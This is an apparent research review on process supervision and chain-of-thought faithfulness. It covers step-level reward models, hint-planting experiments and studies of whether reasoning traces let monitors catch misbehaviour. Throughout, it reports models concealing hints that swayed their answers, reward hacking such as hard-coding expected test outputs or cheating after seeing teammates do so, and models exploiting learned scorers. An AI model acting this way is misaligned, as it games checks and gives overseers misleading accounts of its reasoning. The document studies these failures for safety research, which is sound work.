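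One of these problems asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly found 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and gave the right answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues also trained both kinds of scorer and used them to choose among solutions. Among the process-based model's right answers, the share with a wrong step fell from 11.4% to 4.4% with the outcome scorer and to 3.5% with the step scorer. The outcome scorer did surprisingly well. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that it learned to recognize correct steps because that is easier than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may be specific to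 mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) made the comparison with many more labels and harder problems, from the MATH set. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current step scorer had rated highly, because these best reveal its weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

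The best step scorer picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test with smaller models. They used the large step scorer to label the same solutions by step and by outcome, and the small scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because the earlier study had too few step labels.

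These results measure how well a scorer selects solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment can't show whether step feedback changes how a model reaches its answers.

### Step labels without people

Labeling hundreds of thousands of steps by hand is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to do it automatically, and used the resulting scorer both to select solutions and as a reward. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the general method. A program cuts a solution after a step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how many of these continuations, or rollouts, end in the known answer:

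label for step t = rollouts that reach the right answer ÷ rollouts tried.

*Math-Shepherd* reports that its labels correlate strongly with human ones. But they measure whether a model can still reach the correct answer from a given step, which is different from whether the step is right.

Suppose we cut the invented solution after "10 × 3 = 40" and run eight rollouts from there. The question is still in the prompt, so six of them might correct the error and finish with 25. The wrong line then gets a label of 0.75. Such recoveries are common on easy problems. With rollouts from Gemma-2-9B, for example, most of the steps that Jia and Mu altered in GSM8K solutions would have been labeled good.

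Rollouts can also give a correct step a low label. If 40 more steps follow it, and the model gets each one right 96% of the time, only about 20% of the rollouts (0.96^40) will succeed. Rollouts from a better model would give the same step a higher label.

*SPRM* (2026) makes the related criticism that these labels don't isolate what each step contributed. One remedy is to subtract the previous line's label from each line's label. If all eight rollouts succeed after the first line and six succeed after the second, the second line gets −0.25, which correctly marks it as harmful. However, all eight will probably succeed after the third line, because 25 is now written down. The third line then gets +0.25, even though "40 − 5 = 25" is false and only hides the earlier mistake.

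Some newer step labels come from a model's internal computations. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses a teacher model that routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and labels a step by how confident the routing is. This takes few resources, but confident routing doesn't guarantee that the step is correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a symbolic checker to build faulty solutions, which gives the exact position of the first error.

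### Where step scoring stands

DeepSeek tried step scorers while developing its reasoning model R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts when it published the model in January 2025. It gave three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labeling doesn't scale. Finally, a model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer. R1 learned to reason mainly from rewards that simple rules could compute, such as whether the final answer was correct.

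Benchmarks have supported the doubts about learned scorers. ProcessBench tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in a solution. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), step scorers mostly failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and general language models prompted to critique a solution step by step did better. In May 2026, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* still described finding the first error as difficult. Developers have nevertheless extended step scoring to other fields. *BioPRM* (2026) checks biological laboratory protocols and cites earlier scorers for science and medicine.

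He and colleagues give a theoretical reason why some traces are hard to score. A scorer that reads a solution in one forward pass has the same depth limit as a model that answers immediately. It can check a trace in which each line follows easily from the question and a few earlier lines. In the cup problem, for example, it can check every move at the same time and then confirm that all the checks passed. If the trace skips from the first move to the hundredth, the scorer would have to work out the skipped steps itself. If the trace gives only the final order, a scorer that could recognize the right order could also solve the problem by testing all 60 possible orders in parallel.

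A checker that writes out its own reasoning first doesn't have this limit. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains such a checker, which reads a whole proof, describes its flaws and then scores it. The developers noticed that the checker could give the right score while describing flaws that didn't exist, which is the same problem of right answers with wrong reasoning that it was supposed to detect. They therefore trained another checker to assess whether the flaws were real. This problem doesn't arise when a proof is written in a formal language, because an ordinary program can check every line.

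*VeriGate* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's warning that models trained directly on step scores can learn to produce whatever the scorer wrongly favors, without reasoning any better. In general, rewarding traces for how they look can make them less informative.

### Valid steps and used steps

Counting, tracking and arithmetic avoid most of these difficulties, because a program can label every step exactly and there is no learned scorer to exploit. Even with perfect labels, though, process supervision rewards a valid step whether or not the model used it to reach its answer.

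This is because a step label depends only on the question and the text. In the earlier 95-step addition, one model may take 763 from its last line and another may get it from a formula, yet they can write the same correct lines. They then receive the same reward at every step, so the labels don't favor the first model.

A hard enough task can make a model depend on its written steps, which labelling the steps can't do. If the model can't solve a problem without writing steps, it has to use them to earn any reward for the answer. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained on the A5 problem still depended on their traces after reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers. When a model can solve a problem at once, it doesn't have to use what it writes to earn a reward for either its steps or its answer.

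In Ought's original proposal, later steps were more certain to depend on intermediate results. One network might turn a question into search queries, a second might pick out relevant passages, and a third might summarize them. The third network has to work from the passages it receives, whereas a single network that writes the whole trace can always go back to the question instead of relying on its earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues made the same distinction in 2022, warning that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning unless the system is strictly modular.

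In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that require evidence from several documents. A verifier checked whether each step relied only on the evidence the question needed. Training reinforced only the supported steps in answers that earned above-average rewards, and penalized only the unsupported steps in answers that earned less. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary outcome training hardly changed it. Average accuracy was about the same under both methods, at 82.4% and 82.8%. Gui and colleagues call the supported steps "faithful", but their measure doesn't show whether the answers depended on them.

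Researchers could use a probe task to test whether rewarding correct steps makes a model rely on them more. They could train two copies of one model on the same arithmetic procedures, rewarding one copy only for the answer and the other for each correct line as well. They would then change a value in the written steps and measure how often each copy's answer changes accordingly. If the second copy writes more correct lines but its answers reflect the changed values no more often than the first copy's, the step rewards have improved the text without making the model rely on it more. The problems should vary in length, because both copies may already depend on their steps in the longest ones.

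### Labels for steps that nobody can read

Some models reason without writing out their steps, so step labels can't help them just by improving the text. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) studies models that learn to replace written steps with internal states. One of the training methods it covers, COCONUT, starts with fully written reasoning. Every few rounds, it replaces one more written step with a list of numbers that the network feeds back into itself.

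Each problem described links between concepts and asked which of two candidates could be reached from a starting point. For 405 problems, a search program found a small change to the links that made the other candidate correct. The researchers then measured

responsiveness = problems right both before and after the change ÷ problems right before it.

As training replaced the second and third written steps, the accuracy of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, rose from 72.8% to 90.6% on the original problems. Its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, as it increasingly kept its old answer when a link changed. The edits themselves were not the problem, since late in training the model was right 96.8% of the time after changes that left the answer the same, but 20.9% of the time after changes that reversed it. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought that the model's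 reasoning was improving.

To find what caused the drop in responsiveness, the researchers delayed replacing the third step by six rounds, and the drop came six rounds later. They then trained the internal state at each replaced step to predict the start of the concept that the written step would have reached. In a new set of runs, final responsiveness rose from 0.10 to 0.30, and accuracy rose too.

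This is good evidence that step labels can change a model's computation, since there was no text for them to improve. But the effect was limited. A model that wrote out its steps had a responsiveness of about 0.73, although it was less accurate on the original problems. The labels also specified what each state should contain, which is more direct than rewarding text once it is written. Jin and colleagues tested the labels on only one small model and one task. Responsiveness doesn't have to fall as accuracy rises. When COCONUT models learned to answer GSM8K problems with a number instead of choosing between two options, their answers became more sensitive to the internal states during training.

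### Training the answer to depend on the trace

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026), Jinghan Jia, Joe Benton and Eric Easley leave the reward alone and instead change which parts of the text the model learns from. They want the prompt to affect the answer only through the trace, so they set three conditions: the trace should contain enough to determine the answer, the prompt should add nothing further once the trace is known, and changing the trace should change the answer.

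The model writes its solutions and earns its rewards in the usual way, and the researchers change only how they compute the updates to its weights. One method stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt during that computation, so the update can't strengthen a direct route from question to answer. Another, called CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the reasoning trace contribute to the update.

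They tested four such methods on multiplication and division problems with Gemma3-1B. Each prompt included a hint, a number that a Stanford professor had supposedly guessed, which was correct 75% of the time. A model could score about 75% by copying the hint without doing any arithmetic. Under standard training, accuracy leveled off near that figure, and the model followed wrong hints more and more often while rarely including them in its trace.

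All four methods substantially raised the share of traces that contained the hinted number. This measure is hard to interpret, because when the hint is right, a trace that honestly calculates the answer contains the same number. A causal test gives better evidence. The researchers changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the trace, measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the model's answers, and calculated

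(shift from trace − shift from prompt) ÷ (shift from trace + shift from prompt).

If changing the trace shifts the answer by 0.6 and changing the prompt shifts it by 0.2, the result is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. A positive value means the trace affects the answer more than the prompt does. Under standard training the value fell steadily further below zero, but for three of the new methods it stayed near or above zero.

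An answer can depend on the trace even when the reasoning in it is bad. For example, "the professor guessed 48, so the answer is 48" meets all three conditions without any arithmetic. Process supervision has the opposite weakness, since it can reward correct arithmetic that the model never uses. On a probe task, developers could combine the two by checking the lines of the trace with a program and altering the update so that the answer depends on them. Of the four methods, only CoT Gradient made the model much more accurate when the hint was wrong, which suggests that it partly prevented the shortcut as well as exposing it.

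In the researchers' other experiments, the shortcuts mostly remained but became easier to see. Models that had to repair faulty programs learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table. Their traces almost never showed this with standard training, but did so much more often with three of the four methods. After training on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, Qwen2.5-7B followed wrong hints about as often with CoT Gradient as with standard training. With CoT Gradient, the hint appeared in about 90% of the traces where the model followed it, while with standard training that share fell during training. Accuracy without hints was the same for both.

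Training can also reward traces that help predict the model's behavior. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a second model a question, the first model's trace and its answer, and had it predict what the first model would answer if the question changed, for instance if a hint were removed. Traces that led to correct predictions were rewarded. A trace therefore scored well if it cited a hint that had changed the answer, and poorly if it cited one that had made no difference as the reason for the answer.

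For gpt-oss-120b, this added 35 points to the score for detecting hints that had influenced the answer. The score balances missed cases against false alarms. When the changed question was a related one with no hint, predictions improved by only about 2 points. The training hints all pointed toward an answer, and detection did not improve for hints against one.

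## Needed steps that leave out the reasons

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that relies on its written steps may still leave out part of what produced its answer.

This failure can seldom occur in counting and arithmetic, because a stray suggestion that changes the total leaves an error that a program can find. But there are several defensible ways to weigh twenty facts about a patient, so a model making a diagnosis could give one fact too much weight and still write a sensible argument that never mentions it.

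### Planting a hint

Researchers usually study omitted influences by planting a hint. They ask each question with and without it, keep the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples where the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 36%, and that the traces contained justifications for the wrong answers but didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned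 the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. With the five hints that added text to the prompt, models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on a model's size.

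A second scoring method searched each trace for key phrases and sent only the traces that contained none to a panel of three language models. It gave quite different results.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
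| Tags in the prompt contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor, includes a promise to solve the problem independently and then arrives at the professor's answer would pass the phrase search but could fail Claude's check. DeepSeek-R1's rate also rose from 39% in the earlier study to 74.8% here, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly. We therefore learn little about a model from a single hint-test percentage unless we also know how the hints were worded and who or what judged the traces.

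Some switches also happen by chance. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 hard science questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had given the right answer, the test would have counted these as 16 cases of using the hint without mentioning it. Young's hints point to wrong answers, which makes such chance switches rarer.

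Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they replaced such traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model, so the trace had mattered in those cases. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly by changing what the model writes in the trace.

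They then sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor was close to 90%. A 13% chance of a mention in each trace would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 89%). At that rate, someone who reads the one trace that the model actually wrote would usually see no mention of the hint. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra samples hardly helped.

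### Hints that take work to use

A model can use a hint such as "the professor thinks it's C" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't have to write the hint down. The omission may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning that the model can't do without writing. This matters for monitoring, where developers read traces, or have another model read them, to catch misbehavior. If a harmful plan takes many steps, the model may have to write them down.

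Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They gave Gemini models graduate-level science questions with no hint, a simple hint that stated a wrong answer, or a complex hint whose answer the model had to compute. The models often followed simple hints and frequently hid that they had. They gave the complex hint's answer hardly more often than they would have by chance, and when they did follow the hint, they usually wrote out the computation.

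Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. One of their complex hints is (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. The researchers used only questions that a model could normally answer, because a model that can't answer a question is more likely to take a hint. They measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5.

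The two figures use different definitions of disclosure, though. The judge checked whether the trace referred to the supplied answer when the hint was simple, and whether it contained the computation when the hint was complex. A trace that works out 26 mod 4 and then presents C as the result of a physics argument would count as disclosing the hint. The researchers also can't tell whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't solve them without writing out the computation or because having to reason about a hint made them less inclined to use it.

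Whether a model has to write out a hint to solve it also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately models solved the hint itself with and without a trace. For hints based on multiplying numbers of three to five digits, the trace raised accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but by at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Models often wrote out even the hints they could solve without a trace. This helps monitoring now, but further training could remove the habit because the models didn't need to write these hints out.

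METR ran a larger test of the same idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. It replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. It kept only the problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the hint. Some of the 131 hints stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as a note in a program that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR classed a hint as needing a trace if the model had at most a 1% chance of solving it when it had to reply at once.

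Out of 21,272 runs with hints that needed a trace, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its work on the hint nor mentioned using it. But a run passed if the trace did either. In one of METR's hypothetical examples, the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and gets 23, but attributes the idea to a dream. It passes because the work is there, although the stated reason is false. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the hint, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard hints.

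METR argues that a monitor may not need an honest explanation. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the trace, but not the hint, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had solved the problem itself. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on hints that a model could use without showing it in the trace, presumably because the traces contained no convincing solution to the hard problem. However, the comparison made o3's task easier, because the runs that didn't use a hint came from problems the model could sometimes solve, while the runs that did came from problems it couldn't.

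METR also had to instruct the models to use the hints, because without such an instruction Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Such instructions may make an influence easier to spot. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan (2026) tested the same nudge in two forms, first as a direct instruction to act on it and conceal it, and then as a casual aside. The aside still changed behavior, but monitors detected it 41 to 46 percentage points less often in two of the four settings.

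### A diagnosis that needs writing

A model has to write out its work to use METR's hard hints, but a patient's sex can influence its answer without any written work. METR expected that simple influences, such as a job applicant's membership of a protected group, might leave no sign in a trace. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested such influences in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using problems that the model did need a trace to answer.

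In their main example, Qwen3-8B reads 22 facts about a patient, including age, sex and hormone levels, and chooses among ten thyroid diagnoses. To establish that the trace was necessary, the researchers made the model answer immediately and kept only the patients for whom it gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%. For these patients, the model couldn't have settled on the right answer first and then written a justification for it.

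They then removed one fact from the prompt and sampled about a thousand traces with it and a thousand without it. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then

minimum share influenced = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, assuming the model can't do better when it ignores this fact than when the prompt omits it. The true share may be higher, because the model may also have used the patient's sex in cases it could have solved without it.

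The minimum averaged 19% for sex and 24% for a sentence about whether the patient had a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Another language model checked whether each trace used the fact in its reasoning. Repeating the fact in an opening summary of the patient didn't count. The traces almost never used either fact. People who checked random samples of these traces agreed with the model's assessment every time.

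The 19% and 24% are calculated only from patients for whom removing the fact lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. The researchers left out the other patients because small effects are hard to measure. For the diagnosis they studied most closely, a mild form of underactive thyroid, 13 patients qualified for sex and 14 for the thyroxine sentence. The result shows that the failure exists, but not how common it is across all diagnoses.

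The researchers' second measure tests whether the model needs its trace only to interpret the hormone levels and takes account of sex in the last pass, when it gives the answer. They took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then put the sex back into the prompt, froze the trace and its internal states, and let the network make one more pass to answer. If the model could apply the influence in that pass, the answer should have shifted about as much as it did when the model wrote a whole new trace. It shifted only about 7% as much for sex and 14% as much for the thyroxine sentence. Most of the influence must have worked through the trace, even though the trace didn't mention it.

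The researchers don't know how the patient's sex affected the diagnosis. It may have influenced many small judgments. It may also have changed what counted as a normal hormone level, so that the model could write "slightly high" in its trace without adding "for a man". The second explanation is fairly innocent, but a reader who wanted to know whether sex affected the diagnosis would still get the wrong impression.

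These results are compatible with METR's. In METR's hard cases, the model had to compute something from the hint, and the computation appeared in the trace. In the thyroid cases, the model had to write about hormones, and sex could affect what it wrote without needing a separate step. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the influence itself requires many consecutive passes, but they haven't tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. A proof that a task requires written steps doesn't show that everything influencing the answer must appear in those steps.

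### Contradictions without a planted hint

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes that a hint test plants one known cue and measures one effect chosen in advance. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated influences on answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", in which one answer must be yes and the other no. Fifteen models answered each question ten times.

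In one pair of questions, the first was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and the reason given in one of them was that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern. When the researchers reversed the question, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The reason given in one trace was that places on different continents aren't meaningfully south of each other. Each argument looks passable alone, so a reader needs both to see that something other than geography was driving the answer.

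The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model tended to give the same wrong answer across similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The lowest rates mean little because the researchers estimate that about 2% of their questions were still ambiguous.

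The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls. In about half of the contradictory pairs, the two traces contained different facts, such as two release dates for one film, so faulty recall could be the cause. But in a typical model, 18% of the contradictory pairs had the same facts and differed only in the argument, which recall can't explain. Part of the bias was also detectable in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

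Arcuschin and colleagues found a different failure among answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. One problem is to find every whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, showed that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which makes the left side 14, and 14 isn't 4 times a whole number. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The final answer, n = 1, is right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

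Models trained to reason at length took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers. Memorization doesn't seem to fully explain the shortcuts, because they also appeared on an exam published after the models' training data ended. The method can show that the written argument doesn't support the right answer, but not where that answer came from. The omission is easier to catch than the one in the thyroid cases, because a careful mathematician can find the gap from the trace alone.

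### A sum with a suggested total

Testers can check whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding information to an arithmetic problem that shouldn't change the result. Barez and colleagues propose asking a model for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimeters and adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that copies the 32 without mentioning the line has left out what changed its answer. They also describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The trace gave a cosine as 0.8, and an analysis of the model's internal states showed that it had worked backward from the 4 to get that value.

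A program can catch this kind of backward work in a sum. Suppose the prompt lists receipts for 47, 38, 65, 29, 84 and 56 and adds that a colleague who hasn't seen them guesses a total of 329. The correct running totals are 85, 150, 179, 263 and 319. If the model answers 329, it may have written 179 + 84 = 273, and the program will flag that line whether or not the trace mentions the colleague. To test whether the guess caused the error, the tester changes the guess to 309 and checks whether the answer goes from 10 too high to 10 too low.

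This version may yield few cases, because a good model will ignore the guess and add correctly. It also lacks a choice that the model could defend either way, which is what made the diagnosis hard to check. The tester can add such a choice by making the last digit of the final receipt unreadable, leaving "5?", and asking for a best estimate of the total. The first five receipts still come to 263. If the colleague's guess is 321, the model can match it by reading the last receipt as 58. Every line will then be correct, and no one will be able to tell from a single trace that the guess mattered.

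Comparing many runs with and without the colleague's guess will show how often the trace leaves out the guess's influence. If the model reads the receipt as 58 in 60% of runs with the guess and 10% without it, the formula from the thyroid study gives (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6, so the guess influenced at least 83% of those readings. If only 30% of the traces with that reading mention the guess as a reason, at least 53% were influenced by it and don't mention it. The list should be long enough that the model can't add it without writing. The model then needs the trace to reach the total, but it can silently find the reading that matches the guess with one subtraction, 321 − 263 = 58.

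## From checkable tasks to tasks nobody can check

A model adding up receipts may have to judge what an unreadable one says, but most of the task is a sum that can be checked. Much of the work people give models is mostly judgement, with no sum to check. Suppose a city gives a model 60 bridge inspection files, one per bridge, and asks which bridges to repair first. An engineer could check the answer only by reading all the files, and another engineer might still disagree. The city wants to know whether the model worked through the files or skimmed a few and wrote something plausible.

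The city could try to find out by reasoning from a probe task. The model added a long list of receipts line by line, and its answer changed when a tester altered a running total. The city might conclude from this that the model works step by step and will also do so on the bridges.

### What the inference assumes

Results from a checkable task apply to an uncheckable one only if the model uses the same kind of computation on both, and even two counting tasks can differ in this. Dai and Fan gave six open models sequences in which the item to count was mixed with other items. The totals were far below each model's limit for identical items, yet the models got only 10% to 48% of them right when they answered immediately. If a few distractors can lower accuracy this much, we can't assume that a method for adding receipts will also work for comparing bridges.

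The model also has to need its written steps as much for the bridges as it did for the receipts. Jia and Mu found that models tend to depend more on their steps as tasks get harder for them, so the steps might matter even more for the bridges. But even on a hard task, a model can skip the work if it can produce an acceptable answer without it. A model that knows a lot about bridges could write a sensible ranking from just each bridge's age and type, which are on the first page of the file.

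Incentives may differ too. Training on checkable answers penalizes the wrong total that results from skipping a receipt. But someone who grades a finished text may rate it just as highly when the model has skipped a bridge file, because the omission leaves no visible error. The setting can also change how a model behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat by submitting work that passed an automated check without solving the problem. Testing one model at a time would miss the effect of teammates, since agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

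The last assumption is that developers haven't trained the model on tasks like the probe. *REASONING GYM* (2025) presents a collection of programs that generate training problems, including arithmetic and algebra. When researchers trained a small model on some tasks in a field, its scores also rose on held-out tasks in that field, by 6.3 points in arithmetic and 11.7 in algebra. A new arithmetic probe can therefore lose its value before anyone uses it, just as existing probes can when models improve.

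### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose we start out thinking that a model is as likely as not to work step by step on a probe. In this example, with invented numbers, models that work step by step pass 95% of the time and models that take a shortcut pass 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model works step by step, given that it passed:

P(stepwise | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.54.

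The pass raises our belief only from 50% to 54%, because we would have expected a pass either way. If models with a shortcut passed only 5% of the time, a pass would raise it to 95%.

| Models with a shortcut pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 54% | 20% |
| 5% of the time | 95% | 5% |

When shortcuts usually succeed, a failure is much more informative than a pass. Models that use a shortcut then fail four times as often as stepwise ones (20% compared with 5%) but pass almost as often. A failure is this informative only if stepwise models rarely fail for other reasons. If a confusing answer format made them fail 20% of the time too, a failure would leave our belief that the model works step by step at 50%.

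Giving the model more problems of the same kind may add little evidence, because a shortcut that works on one problem usually works on the next. If the results were independent, ten passes on the easier probe would raise our belief to about 85%, but with a shared shortcut they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one pass.

A failed count is a special case, because a model that loses track of identical items may still be able to do written work. Dai and Fan also had 13 models follow four objects through a series of swaps, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, 12 of the 13 could follow longer series, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. Their counting capacity rose only 1.07-fold. If models that are good at written work fail the count about as often as models that are bad at it, a failure shouldn't change our view of their written work.

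The probabilities so far concern only the probe, so we need two more to estimate how the model will handle the bridges. Suppose a model that works step by step on the probe has a 60% chance of doing so on the bridges, and a model that takes a shortcut on the probe has a 30% chance. Before the test, the probability that the model will work through the bridge files is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45%. After a pass on the harder probe, it is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 59%. Even if we were certain that the model worked step by step on the probe, it would be only 60%. Nobody has measured these two chances for work like the bridge assessment, and if they were equal, the probe would be useless for this purpose.

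### Counting and longer tasks

Dai and Fan looked for a link between simple counting and longer work by comparing models' counting capacities with their results on 66 public benchmarks. METR's task horizon was among the three benchmarks that had the highest correlations with counting. It is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

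| Benchmark | Correlation with counting capacity | Correlation after controlling for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Balrog (playing games) | 0.87 (16 models) | 0.07 (13 models) |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) | 0.80 (49 models) | 0.30 (43 models) |
| METR's task horizon | 0.78 (27 models) | 0.74 (24 models) |

Better models tend to do better at everything, which alone could produce a high correlation. The researchers therefore controlled for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The last column shows the correlation that remains after subtracting what the index predicts for each result. Only the correlation with METR's horizon stays high, at 0.74 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.87).

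Anyone who screens 66 benchmarks should expect about three to pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. The standard correction multiplies the p-value by the number of benchmarks. For METR's horizon, this raises the p-value from 0.00005 to about 0.003, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck in the screening.

It is much less certain that the count improves predictions. The researchers predicted the task horizons of each company's models using only the other companies' models. The index alone explained 81% of the variation, and adding the count raised this to 90%. When they resampled the 24 models to see how stable the gain was, they got a gain of 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −24 to 30.

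Some models don't fit the pattern. Over four releases of Claude Opus, from 4 to 4.6, the horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600 items. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lost count at 43 items but had a horizon of 224 minutes. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro counted further, to 120 items, but had a horizon of 39 minutes.

The link between counting and tracking swaps also depends partly on which models are included. When the models answered without reasoning, the correlation between the two tasks was 0.66 across all 22 models, but 0.31 excluding the five Anthropic models.

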